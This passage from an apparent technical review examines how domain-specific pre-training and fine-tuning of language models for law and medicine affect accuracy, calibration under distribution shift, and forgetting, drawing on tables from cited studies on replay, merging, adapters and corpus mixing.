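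Classifiers built on general encoders lost 20 to 27 points of macro-F1 when they were trained on pre-war decisions and tested on wartime ones, while those built on legal encoders lost only 11 to 12. Ovcharov therefore suggests in the abstract that legal pre-training captures more stable features of legal language. In the conclusion, however, Ovcharov calls the legal encoders fragile over time, because they also lost accuracy on older cases when they were fine-tuned on one period after another.

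A better measure of the loss helps with this disagreement. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, point out that a classifier may score lower on new text just because the new text is harder. Suppose a model trained on one kind of text scores 90 on that kind and 75 on a second kind. If a model trained on the second kind scores only 80 on it, unfamiliarity explains five of the 15 lost points. Calderon and colleagues call the 15-point loss the source drop and the five-point loss the target drop. In more than 14,000 combinations of model, task and text type, a large source drop often reflected a move to harder text.

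The table shows both measures, calculated from Ovcharov's scores. The target drop is the gap in scores on wartime decisions between a classifier trained on wartime decisions and one trained on pre-war decisions.

| Encoder | Trained and tested pre-war | Trained pre-war, tested wartime | Trained and tested wartime | Source drop | Target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, base | 67.2 | 46.9 | 60.3 | 20.3 | 13.4 |
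| General, large | 68.2 | 41.0 | 59.1 | 27.2 | 18.1 |
| Legal, base | 49.1 | 37.9 | 56.3 | 11.2 | 18.4 |
| Legal, large | 54.2 | 42.0 | 56.2 | 12.2 | 14.2 |

Measured by target drop, the legal encoder lost more than the general one at base size and less at large size. The legal encoders had small source drops largely because their pre-war scores were already low. These results give no consistent evidence that legal pre-training protects a classifier against change over time.

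The experiment also provides little evidence about well-matched legal encoders. Legal pre-training in other languages may not help much with Ukrainian, and none of the encoders did well. A classical method that weights words by how often they occur averaged 79.8, against 64.7 for the best encoder. The classical method processed whole texts, while the encoders read only the first 512 tokens. Ovcharov also fine-tuned XLM-R on Swiss cases and applied it directly to Ukrainian ones, where it scored between 33 and 36 on a two-way choice. Random guessing would give about 50. Fine-tuning on the Swiss cases before the Ukrainian ones raised scores by 3 to 10 points, but the source drop over time stayed at about 21.

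### Overconfidence on degraded images

Neither study of change over time measured calibration. The closest direct test of how specialist pre-training affects calibration on unfamiliar inputs comes from satellite images. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) compared eight encoders pre-trained on satellite or aerial images with seven pre-trained on ordinary photographs. The researchers froze every encoder, trained the same kind of output layer on top and tested each model on four image classification datasets. They then repeated the tests on images with artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur.

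On undamaged images, the specialists and the general encoders performed about equally, with average accuracies of 0.847 and 0.839 and ECEs of 0.034 and 0.038. Under medium cloud, ECE rose to 0.44 for the specialists and 0.25 for the general encoders on the two datasets where all encoders received the same colour channels. The specialists became more overconfident than the general encoders at every severity and with every kind of damage.

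Lehmann and colleagues suggest that the specialists stay confident on damaged images because their internal representations change little. The output layer then keeps nearly the same confidence even when the damage has removed the information it needs. The similarity between representations before and after damage, where 1 means no change, was about 0.82 for the specialists and 0.61 for the general encoders. About 14% of the specialists' answers on damaged images were confident errors on strongly affected images, compared with 6% for the general encoders. The researchers present this mechanism as a hypothesis because all of their evidence for it is correlational.

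Temperature scaling fitted on undamaged images did not solve the problem. Replacing the output layer with a Gaussian process, a method that estimates the uncertainty of its predictions, roughly halved ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on undamaged images. Abstention did not help much either, because many errors were among the most confident answers.

The image results may not carry over to legal text, because cloud over a field is a different kind of change from slang in a legal question, and legal classifiers usually fine-tune the whole encoder. Legal-BERT's error on Reddit also seems to have been largely underconfidence, whereas the image encoders were overconfident. Both studies show that results on familiar data can be misleading. Among the image encoders, the ranking by ECE on undamaged images had almost no relation to the ranking under medium cloud (rank correlation 0.07).

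## Domain training and calibration in large language models

Most of the evidence so far concerns encoders, which classify texts after fine-tuning on labelled examples. Large language models such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma write their answers one token at a time, and most users describe the task to them in words. A developer can specialise such a model for law or medicine through its pre-training text, its later training on instructions, or both, and each choice may change the model's confidence differently.

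Confidence is also harder to measure when a model writes its own answers. On a multiple-choice question, a program can read off the probability of each answer letter. On other questions, it can ask the model how sure it is, or generate many answers and count how often they agree. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out that a model can be well calibrated by one of these measures and poorly calibrated by another. They found no calibration figures in the public reports on nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

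### SaulLM-7B and continued pre-training

Continued pre-training serves the same purpose for a large language model as further pre-training does for an encoder, but the model usually learns by predicting the next token instead of filling in gaps. Training adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of each token that actually comes next.

An early legal example is SaulLM-7B (Colombo, Pires et al., 2024), which was built from Mistral 7B, a general model with 7 billion parameters. Colombo, Pires and colleagues collected 94 billion tokens of court decisions, contracts, statutes, patents and other documents, and had 30 billion left after cleaning the text and removing duplicates. They added about 2% general text from Wikipedia, Stack Exchange and GitHub, a practice called replay, because a model that trains on one kind of text can lose abilities it learned from others. They could not use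 Mistral's original training text, the natural choice, because its developers had not disclosed it.

Colombo and colleagues then trained SaulLM-7B to follow instructions, using 600,000 general examples and artificial conversations about legal documents. On a version of LegalBench, a set of 162 legal reasoning tasks, the best general model of this size scored 0.55 in balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on each class. SaulLM-7B scored 0.59 after training on general instructions alone and 0.61 after training on legal instructions as well. It did worse than Mistral on tasks that require applying a rule to facts and drawing a conclusion, which they say depend more on deduction than on legal knowledge. They did not test calibration.

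Niklaus, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *LawInstruct*, separated the effects of legal pre-training and instruction tuning. They used Flan-T5, a general model already trained to follow instructions, in four sizes from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. They tuned one copy of each size on a mixture of legal and general instructions, and pre-trained another copy further on English legal text before tuning it the same way. The table gives average scores on LegalBench out of 100.

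| Flan-T5 size | Original model | Instruction tuning | Legal pre-training, then instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 25.3 | 34.9 | 39.3 |
| Base | 29.9 | 44.9 | 44.6 |
| XL | 50.1 | 58.1 | 55.9 |
| XXL | 31.3 | 59.6 | 59.1 |

Legal pre-training improved results beyond instruction tuning alone only for the smallest model. The researchers suggest that larger models may already remember more from general pre-training, but they changed the training task and the input length between pre-training and instruction tuning, which may have lost some of the benefit. The 28-point gain of the largest model, XXL, is doubtful because LegalBench's developers had measured 60.1 for the original version, about the same as its score in this study after legal training.

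More recent medical results also show a limited gain. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) trained eight Qwen models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on 9.5 billion tokens of German medical web text. They then averaged each model's parameters with those of its original version to preserve its conversational ability. At 18 points in training, they tested the models on medical exam questions and had GPT-5-mini, a general model, compare their written replies with those of the original models.

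Preference scores for the models' replies improved sooner than exam accuracy, reaching 90% of their total gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, compared with 3.5 billion for exam accuracy. With only six models to compare, this difference falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). Clarity and helpfulness levelled off early, while factual quality kept rising until the end. On HealthBench, where doctors wrote the marking criteria, only two of the eight models finished above their starting point. Doll and colleagues warn that brief medical training can make a model sound authoritative without increasing its knowledge. Readers often judge an answer by its tone, so this is a form of overconfidence that ECE on exam questions would not detect.

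A larger general model was usually still more accurate than a specialised smaller one. The adapted Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters reached about 85% of the exam accuracy of the next size up, and those with 4 and 8 billion reached at least 92.5%. *Mind the Gap* (2025) found a similar limit in English. Biomedical models tended to beat general ones at around 8 billion parameters, but the general Llama-3.1-70B beat its biomedical counterpart of the same size. The paper's results also suggest that gains in accuracy can bring overconfidence.

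### Loss of general ability

Catastrophic forgetting happens when training on new material overwrites parameters that a model needs for its earlier abilities. Recent studies find it less severe than the name suggests. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) compared general Qwen models with versions given continued pre-training on code or mathematics. Forgetting was low to moderate, with less in larger models and the most in the mathematical models. Doll and colleagues found no catastrophic forgetting on general tests, although averaging in the original parameters probably helped prevent it.

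Developers can limit the loss in several ways. *Mecellem Models* (2026) trained Turkish legal models in stages, first on general text, then on legal text and then on complex legislation, repeating some earlier material along the way. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, describes a recipe that raises the learning rate again at the start of each new corpus and replays a little of the original text. This recipe kept the loss on the original text close to negligible for models with 405 million and 10 billion parameters.

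When a legal model forgets something, legal text is not necessarily the cause. *CapTrack* (2026) trained the same models on equal amounts of legal and general instructions and found no consistent advantage for general instructions, which caused slightly more forgetting in mathematics and reasoning but made models less sensitive to prompt wording. In the LawInstruct experiments, no size of Flan-T5 lost accuracy overall on MMLU, an exam benchmark with 57 subjects, although the XL model got worse at science and mathematics. Tuning the XL model on legal instructions alone lowered its LegalBench score, but an equal mixture of legal and general instructions raised it from 48.3 to 59.1.

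Legal training can even help outside law. *LegalOne* (2026) trained a family of legal models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, using only legal tasks. The models' general reasoning unexpectedly improved, perhaps because legal problems also require step-by-step logic. An earlier training stage had slightly weakened the general abilities of the 1.7-billion-parameter model. All these studies measure a model's abilities, so they don't show whether its confidence on general questions remains as reliable as before.

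### Why next-word prediction should produce calibrated answers

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, offer a theory of why a model that has only learned to predict the next word should give calibrated answers. To define confidence for free text, they ask the model the same question 50 times and group the replies by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. The model's confidence in the most common answer is the share of replies that give it.

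The argument rests on the training loss, the negative log-likelihood. Suppose that on many questions a model gives its main answer a probability of 0.7 but is right on only 60% of them. The part of its average loss that depends on this probability is

−0.6 × ln(0.7) − 0.4 × ln(0.3) = 0.696

If the model lowered the probability to 0.6 on all these questions and spread the difference over its other answers in proportion, this would become

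−0.6 × ln(0.6) − 0.4 × ln(0.4) = 0.673

A simple remapping of a miscalibrated model's predicted probabilities would lower its loss. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions exactly when no such remapping would lower its loss on them.

The rest of the argument is only partly proven. The researchers assume that pre-training finds every improvement that is easy for the model to learn. A model writes its answer token by token, so to lower its confidence in "Paris" it must adjust the probability of the first token before it has written the answer. This is easy only if the model can predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone, though it does not have to know which answer is correct.

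The theory predicts that models fresh from pre-training should be calibrated when they answer directly. It also predicts that reinforcement learning and training on people's preferences can break this calibration, because they use a different kind of loss from pre-training, and that step-by-step reasoning can break it too, because the model cannot predict its final answer before working through the problem.

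More than 650 experiments with Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama models, on trivia and mathematics questions, gave largely consistent results. Nearly all pre-trained models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, including some with under a billion parameters. When they reasoned step by step about mathematics, they became underconfident. The most common final answer was almost always right, but many of the 50 attempts at each question gave a different answer.

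Fine-tuned encoders often fail to meet the theory's main assumption, that a well-trained model has already made easy corrections such as temperature scaling. On the human rights cases, temperature scaling removed most of their calibration error.

In theory, continued pre-training should not damage a legal language model's calibration on legal questions, because it uses the same loss as the original pre-training. This reasoning does not extend to questions unlike the new corpus. SaulLM-7B's developers left out preference training because it brought no gain in early tests. Their model should therefore have avoided one likely source of overconfidence, but nobody has measured its calibration to check.

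### Overconfidence after instruction and preference training

Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B to see which stage of training after pre-training worsens calibration. The pre-trained model and a version tuned on example instructions were fairly well calibrated. A third version, also trained on pairs of better and worse replies, was significantly worse calibrated. These results fit the theory, since instruction tuning on examples uses the same loss as pre-training, but they cover only one family of models.

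The effect is large in recent models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares pre-trained and instruction-tuned versions of six models on MMLU, testing the tuned versions both with a plain prompt and in the chat format that marks who is speaking. The paper calculates ECE over the probabilities of all four options rather than just the chosen one, so its values are not comparable with those for encoders.

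| Model | Accuracy (%), pre-trained | Accuracy (%), tuned, chat format | ECE, pre-trained | ECE, tuned, plain prompt | ECE, tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 62.8 | 69.1 | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 74.0 | 79.3 | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 67.7 | 73.0 | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3, 30B | 81.4 | 83.2 | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 49.5 | 58.1 | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
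| Gemma 3, 27B | 73.0 | 74.5 | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Tuning made every model more accurate but less well calibrated. It raised ECE by 0.13 on average, and the chat format added almost 0.03. ECE rose less in the larger model of each family. These models went through several kinds of post-training, so the table cannot be used to separate the effect of preference training from that of instruction tuning.

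Models are more confident in an answer when the chat format presents it as their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each model a question with one of the four options as the answer, placed either in the model's own earlier reply or in the user's message, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. When the answer appeared as the model's own, average confidence was 16 points higher if they read it from the probability of the word "true", 18 points higher if the model stated a percentage, and 27 points higher if it chose from a scale of phrases such as "somewhat high". ECE was higher by 0.10, 0.18 and 0.26 respectively.

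This suggests a simple remedy, in which a program presents the model's answer as the user's suggestion before asking for a confidence score. Doing so improves calibration without retraining, but only partly closes the gap with the pre-trained models. A legal chatbot that rates its own advice in the same conversation is using the less reliable method. None of the six models was specialised for a domain, so the size of the effect in legal or medical models is unknown.

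### Specialist and general models compared

The closest comparison of a specialist large model with its general counterpart concerns medical vocabulary. In *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, Keng and Sun (2026) tested the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B against UltraMedical, a version fine-tuned on medical data. The models had to choose the right definition of a term from five options and decide whether a word in a patient's record was medical jargon. The general model was more accurate on both tasks, scoring 76.1% against 74.1% on definitions and 58.8% against 53.1% on jargon, where guessing would give 50%.

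UltraMedical was also more overconfident than the general model, although the study shows ECE only in a chart. On the jargon task, UltraMedical made 368 errors that the general model avoided, and in 367 of them it labelled an ordinary word, such as "tablet" or "addiction", as jargon. On these errors, the average gap between the logits of its two answers was 3.04, or a confidence of about 0.95. The 197 errors that only the general model made had an average gap of 1.64, or a confidence of about 0.84.

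Keng and Sun traced the problem to a few internal components that push the model towards answering "jargon". The same components mattered in both models, and medical fine-tuning had given them more influence. Reducing that influence raised UltraMedical's accuracy on jargon to 56.1%, still below the general model's. The researchers caution that they could not control how UltraMedical's developers trained it, and that their results concern fine-tuning rather than pre-training on medical text.

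A less closely matched comparison, on questions about medical images, points the same way. *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports an average ECE of 44.3% for a medical version of LLaVA, a model that reads images and text, and 27.7% for the general-purpose Molmo. The study suggests that medical fine-tuning may harm calibration, but the two models differ in many other ways. The medical model's confidence was also useless for deciding when to abstain, because a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one in 49.5% of pairs, about what random scores would give.

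General models also have serious calibration problems in specialist fields. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) found two openly available models strongly overconfident on exam questions. Temperature scaling removed most of the calibration error, but abstention helped substantially only with the more accurate model.

The type of document can also determine whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. In *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains* (2026), the general model GPT-4.1 was mostly underconfident when extracting facts from American drug labels, which follow a standard layout, with an ECE between 0.004 and 0.055 on most sections. Models of the same family were overconfident on radiology reports, which are written in terse shorthand, with an ECE between 0.102 and 0.525.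 A temperature fitted on the drug labels would therefore make the overconfidence on radiology reports worse.

### A corpus filtered for educational text

Most of these comparisons use finished models, whose pre-training nobody outside the company could vary. In *The Magic Correlations*, Google researchers Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) varied the pre-training text. They trained models with 240 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch on nine mixtures of web text, code and curated sources, then tuned each on the same instructions. Among the web sources, FineWeb-Edu keeps only pages that a filter classifies as educational, while RefinedWeb is a broad collection. The study therefore tests what happens when a developer narrows the corpus for quality, rather than specialising in one field.

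The effect on inference between sentences depended on model size. The table shows the change from RefinedWeb to FineWeb-Edu after pre-training. In the study, "alignment" means the correlation between confidence and accuracy.

| Tasks | Model | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 240 million | +5.0 | −0.80 (from 0.68 to −0.12) |
| Inference | 1 billion | −4.4 | +0.16 |
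| Science questions | 240 million | +2.1 | slightly worse |
| Science questions | 1 billion | +2.5 | slightly worse |

On inference, the large model had worse accuracy and better confidence, the opposite of what a developer would have expected from testing the filter on the small model. The larger models also trained on 52 billion tokens instead of 12 billion, so model size may not be the only cause.

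Fan and colleagues measure alignment as the correlation, across benchmarks, between a model's accuracy and its average confidence. This is only a proxy for calibration. Suppose a model scores 50%, 52%, 54% and 56% on four benchmarks with average confidences of 80%, 82%, 84% and 86%. The correlation is a perfect 1, although the model is overconfident by 30 points on every benchmark. If its confidences were instead 56%, 54%, 52% and 50%, the correlation would be −1, the worst possible, even though confidence would always be within six points of accuracy.

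Fan and colleagues interpret negative values as higher confidence in errors, but the correlation also uses averages, so it cannot show whether the model was more or less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones within a benchmark. If each correlation was calculated from only the four inference benchmarks, as the formula implies, it would have to exceed 0.95 to differ significantly from zero, so the fall from 0.68 to −0.12 could be noise.

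For each benchmark, the researchers also checked whether the pre-training mixtures that gave higher confidence before instruction tuning still did so afterwards. The average correlation was 0.68 for the small models and 0.39 for the larger ones, so instruction tuning changed this pattern more in the larger models. Both sizes are tiny by current standards, so this is weak evidence about models with billions of parameters.

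### Small specialists against prompted language models

Organisations also have to choose between a small encoder trained for one job and a large general model that needs only a prompt. *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* compared the two on 30,633 cancer scan reports from Oxford hospitals. Each report has a findings section and a conclusion, and the task is to detect whether the two agree. The researchers created errors by altering conclusions, for instance by swapping "left" with "right" or "mild" with "severe".

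Four BERT models started from random parameters and used a vocabulary drawn from the reports. Pre-training on about 25,000 reports raised the balanced accuracy of the six-layer model from 56.5% to 93.7%, and further training in matching findings to conclusions raised it to 94.4%. The large models received instructions and six worked examples but no additional training. The table gives their results with that prompt.

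| Model | Parameters | Balanced accuracy (%) | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 4 layers | 6 million | 75.9 | 0.165 |
| BERT, 6 to 12 layers | 15–94 million | 93.4–94.6 | 0.027–0.033 |
| Qwen3 | 32 billion | 83.1 | 0.085 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 83.5 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 76.9 | 0.185 |

The BERT models with six or more layers were more accurate and better calibrated than every prompted model. The four-layer model was trained in the same way on the same specialist text but was worse calibrated than Qwen and Llama, so domain training did not guarantee good calibration in a model too small for the task. Asking the large models to rate their own confidence from 1 to 5 did not help, because more than 99% of the ratings were 4 or 5.

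The comparison favours the BERT models, which learned from thousands of artificial errors of the same kinds as those in the test. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama on the same examples, it also reached 94.4%, but they did not report its ECE. They did not try temperature scaling, which might have narrowed the gap. They also did not include a general encoder with the same fine-tuning, so the low ECE may come more from task training than from specialist text.

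The low ECE also depends on how common errors are. About 74% of the test reports contained an error, whereas the study cites an error rate of 3–5% for radiological interpretation. The six-layer model detects 94.7% of errors and raises a false alarm on 5.8% of correct reports. If 4% of reports contained errors and these rates stayed the same, only about 40% of its warnings would be right. Temperature scaling could not fix this because it cannot subtract a constant from every logit. Platt scaling can, but a hospital would need checked reports from its own practice to estimate the constant. The researchers found only seven reports in their test set with errors that doctors had later corrected. The best BERT model and Llama each caught four of them.

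## Choosing a corpus and a training method

A developer who wants a specialist model has to decide which text to train it on, how long to train and how much of the general model to preserve. Most researchers who have compared these options measured either accuracy or how well the model predicts text. Few measured calibration, so a developer has to test it separately.

### Corpus size and distance from the target

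Grangier and Iter (2021), in *The Trade-offs of Domain Adaptation for Neural Language Models*, analyse the choice between a large set of general text and a small set from the target field. For a model trained on either set, the average loss on new text from the field has three parts:

loss on the field's text = entropy + approximation error + estimation error

Entropy is the unpredictability of the field's language, which no model can remove. Approximation error is the extra loss that remains even with the best possible model of the chosen design. Neither depends on which corpus the developer uses. Estimation error is the extra loss from training on a limited sample or on the wrong kind of text, so the better corpus is the one that gives the lower estimation error.

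The estimation error of the small specialist set shrinks towards zero as the set grows. With general text, a gap can remain however much text there is. Grangier and Iter prove that, with enough text and a large enough model, the loss on the field's text is at most its entropy plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the two kinds of text differ:

KL = Σ p(field) × ln [ p(field) / p(general) ]

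Suppose that only three words can follow "The Court finds a". In judgments, the probabilities are 0.7 for "violation", 0.2 for "need" and 0.1 for "way". In general text they are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The entropy of the judgments is 0.80 and their KL divergence from the general text is 0.60, so a model that has learned the general probabilities perfectly has a loss of 1.40 on judgments. Suppose also that the estimation error of a model trained only on judgments is 6 divided by the number of tokens in millions. This error is 1.2 with 5 million tokens, which makes general text the better choice, and 0.3 with 20 million, which makes judgments better. It equals the KL divergence at 10 million tokens.

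The formula also shows why a narrow legal corpus can be a poor match for lay questions. If some wording makes up 10% of the questions but has a probability of 0.001 in the corpus, that wording alone adds 0.1 × ln(100), or 0.46, to the sum.

Pre-training on general text and then on the field's text combines the two sets. Grangier and Iter show that the model's parameters can move from their starting point by no more than the learning rate times the number of steps times the largest update. After a few steps the model is still close to the general one, and after many it approaches a model trained only on the field's smaller set, so the number of steps sets the balance between the two sets. Their analysis covers how well a model predicts text, but not classification or calibration.

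### Corpus mix and sampling weights

A general web corpus contains very little law. For *MultiLegalPile*, Niklaus, Matoshi and colleagues (2023) searched mC4, a multilingual web corpus, for citations such as "Art. 5" or "§ 8" and found legal content in about one document in 1,000. They checked 20 matches in each of five languages, and 85% to 100% were legal text. The search misses legal text without citations, such as a tenant's question about eviction, so the true share is probably higher.

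Giving the legal pages more weight is a poor substitute for having more of them. Grangier and Iter use a standard formula for the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted documents that would give an equally precise estimate:

effective size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

Suppose a corpus has a million web pages, of which 1,000 are legal texts. If each legal text has a weight of 500 and every other page 0.5, the legal texts make up about half of the total weight, but the effective sample size is only about 4,000. A developer with 10,000 suitable legal documents would do better to train on those.

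MultiLegalPile is a 689 GB corpus in 24 languages that combines the legal web pages with court decisions, legislation and other legal text. The legal encoder in Ovcharov's Ukrainian experiments was trained on it. More than half of the corpus is court decisions, more than half is English, and less than 10% is contracts. Like LexLM's developers, Niklaus and colleagues kept American text from dominating by sampling small collections more often than in proportion to their size. For example, if one collection is 99 times as large as another, sampling in proportion to the square root of size raises the smaller one's share from 1% to about 9%. The drawback is that the model passes through the small collections many times.

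The mix of text seems to affect which tasks improve. The table compares the LexGLUE macro-F1 scores of an English encoder trained on MultiLegalPile with those of two others of similar size. Niklaus and colleagues took the scores for the other two from the original benchmark.

| Task | RoBERTa-base | Legal-BERT | MultiLegalPile encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights: articles violated | 59.0 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
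| Human rights: articles allegedly violated | 68.9 | 74.7 | 73.7 |
| US Supreme Court: subject | 62.0 | 66.5 | 66.4 |
| CaseHOLD | 71.4 | 75.3 | 73.3 |
| Contract provisions: type | 82.3 | 83.0 | 82.7 |
| Online terms of service: unfair clauses | 79.2 | 83.0 | 78.7 |
| Average over all seven tasks | 67.5 | 70.8 | 70.5 |

Niklaus and colleagues' new encoder beat RoBERTa-base by two to six points on the tasks about court cases but gained almost nothing on the two contract tasks. They suggest this is because their corpus contains too few contracts. Legal-BERT, whose corpus is 34% contracts, did better on both contract tasks. It also did slightly better on average with only 12 GB of text, so the match between corpus and task may matter more than corpus size. The evidence is limited because each score comes from the best of five runs on development data.

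A developer cannot safely copy another project's data mixture. According to *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026), the ratio that works best in one set-up may not be best for a different model size, training budget or amount of repetition.

### Old or new vocabulary

Niklaus and colleagues compromised between keeping a general vocabulary and starting from scratch. They built a new vocabulary of 128,000 tokens from legal text, but copied the general encoder's embeddings for every token that appeared in both vocabularies and gave the others random initial values. For the first 2.5% of training, they froze the rest of the encoder so that the new embeddings could improve without disrupting it.

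Dropping 122,000 of the general multilingual encoder's 250,000 vocabulary tokens mainly reduced its size, removing about 94 million of its 278 million parameters. The smaller legal encoder scored 66.8 on a multilingual legal benchmark, against 64.2 for the general encoder it started from. This difference combines the effects of the vocabulary change and the legal training text.

Other options need less compute. The survey *On the Domain Adaptation and Generalization of Pretrained Language Models* (Guo and Yu, 2022) describes adding frequent words from the new field to the existing vocabulary. Another method represents a new word as the average of its fragments and needs no further pre-training.

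There is little reason to give an English legal encoder a new vocabulary, because a legal vocabulary barely reduces the number of tokens. Keeping the old vocabulary also allows the adapted model to be merged with the original. Merging averages the two models' parameters one by one, and parameters for different tokens do not correspond.

### Training time and paraphrases

Pre-training for too long on a small corpus can lower accuracy. Lee, Kim and Kang (2021), in *Back-Translated Task-Adaptive Pretraining*, continued BERT's pre-training on the task's own film reviews. Accuracy rose at first but fell after about 80,000 steps. On three datasets of short sentences, with 5,000 to 7,000 examples each, pre-training on the task's own text lowered BERT's accuracy by 0.4 to 0.8 points. Gururangan and colleagues, by contrast, found gains on all eight of their tasks.

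Lee and colleagues addressed this by enlarging the corpus with back-translation. A program produced 20 paraphrases of each sentence by translating it into German and back into English, choosing words partly at random. The model trained on the original sentences first and then on the paraphrases. The table gives accuracy, or macro-F1 for the product reviews, averaged over five runs.

| Task | BERT | With task text | With task text, then paraphrases |
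|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, long | 92.2 | 93.0 | 93.3 |
| Product reviews | 60.8 | 67.0 | 67.3 |
| Film reviews, short (SST2) | 91.0 | 90.6 | 92.4 |
| Film reviews, short (MR) | 86.5 | 85.7 | 86.4 |
| Question types | 96.7 | 96.0 | 96.9 |

The paraphrases mostly repaired the harm, but produced a clear further gain on only one set of short reviews. Simpler changes, such as swapping or deleting words at random, did not help. The paraphrases were most useful with very few examples and also made the classifiers more resistant to misspellings and synonyms.

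Legal text may be harder to paraphrase without changing its meaning. A translation program might turn an "executed" (signed) contract into one that has been carried out. If a larger corpus from the field is available, it is safer to search it for similar sentences, as Gururangan and colleagues did.

### Adapters arranged by field

A developer can also leave the general model unchanged and train small additions to it, using methods such as prefix tuning and adapters. An adapter is a pair of small layers inserted after each layer of the model. The first might compress the layer's output from 768 numbers to 256. The second expands it back to 768, and the result is added to the original output.

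Chronopoulou, Peters and Dodge (2021), in *Efficient Hierarchical Domain Adaptation for Pretrained Language Models*, arranged adapters in a tree on top of GPT-2. Each of four websites had its own adapter. The two sites with scientific articles also shared an adapter, as did the two with reviews, and all four shared one at the root. For each text, the model used only the three adapters on the path from the website to the root and averaged their outputs. Related sites could therefore share learned information without affecting unrelated ones.

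On text from the four sites, the tree cut GPT-2's average perplexity from 27.7 to 15.2. Using a separate adapter for each site gave 15.8, and using one adapter for all four gave 15.9. On other sites, perplexity depended heavily on the choice of path. The table shows perplexity when the model averages the two science paths or the two review paths.

| New website | GPT-2 alone | Science adapters | Review adapters |
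|---|---|---|---|
| NCBI (biomedical papers) | 20.5 | 17.3 | 26.3 |
| TripAdvisor (travel reviews) | 41.3 | 45.6 | 26.0 |

Chronopoulou and colleagues found that their model did worse than GPT-2 alone when it used the wrong adapters. A legal version could have a root for law, branches for jurisdictions and an adapter for each court. It would need a reliable way to choose the right path for a layperson's question, or to bypass the adapters. The extra computation is modest, about 11% in a larger tree with an average of eight adapters on each path. They did not measure calibration.

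### Mixing in general text or merging weights

Two other methods let the whole model learn from the new text and limit what it forgets. Replay mixes general text into the specialist corpus during training. Merging happens afterwards and averages each parameter of the adapted model with the same parameter of the original:

merged = (1 − λ) × original + λ × adapted

With λ = 0 the result is the original model, and with λ = 1 the adapted one.

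*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey from March, found no published study of merging for legal specialisation. In September, *Replay on Demand* (Thede, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared merging with replay on a legal corpus. The corpus was narrow, with about 82% of its text from CaseHOLD. The table gives results for Nemotron, a general model with 12 billion parameters. The last column is the average loss of accuracy on tests of knowledge, reasoning, common sense and languages.

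| Method | Loss on legal text | Rise in loss on general text | Fall in general accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.492 | 0 | 0 |
| Legal text only | 0.972 | 0.553 | 12.2 |
| 10% general text | 0.967 | 0.125 | 6.7 |
| 20% general text | 0.970 | 0.082 | 5.5 |
| 50% general text | 0.992 | 0.024 | 3.6 |
| Merging, λ = 0.4 | 1.100 | 0.135 | 0.5 |
| Merging, λ = 0.6 | 1.013 | 0.256 | 3.0 |
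| Merging, λ = 0.8 | 0.970 | 0.390 | 6.4 |
| Replay on demand | 0.967 | 0.071 | 4.9 |

Adding 10% general text did not hurt performance on legal text and cut the rise in general loss by more than three-quarters. Merging looks worse than replay on general loss but not on accuracy. With λ = 0.4, the merged model kept 75% of the improvement on legal text and lost only half a point of general accuracy. Thede and colleagues ran each configuration once, so small differences may be noise.

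Replay on demand, their own method, chooses the mix of legal and general text during training. It scores each legal passage by how much the model still has to learn from it, and each general passage by how much the model's predictions of it have worsened from their original level. The model trains on the highest-scoring passages. General text is absent at first and makes up 19–32% of the batches near the end.

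Developers may not have a general model's original training text, as was the case with SaulLM, but the same experiments suggest that this need not be a serious obstacle. When Thede and colleagues gave Qwen, whose training text is also undisclosed, 10% of Nemotron's general text, its general accuracy fell by 7.0 points instead of 14.7.

Replay may even help with the specialist task. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that mixing in general text reduced the amount of specialist text that models of 150 million parameters needed by up to about half. But replay does not make up for introducing specialist text late. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) reports that models trained on the specialist text early in pre-training kept their advantage at every level of replay. A developer who starts from a finished general model cannot introduce the text that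 early.

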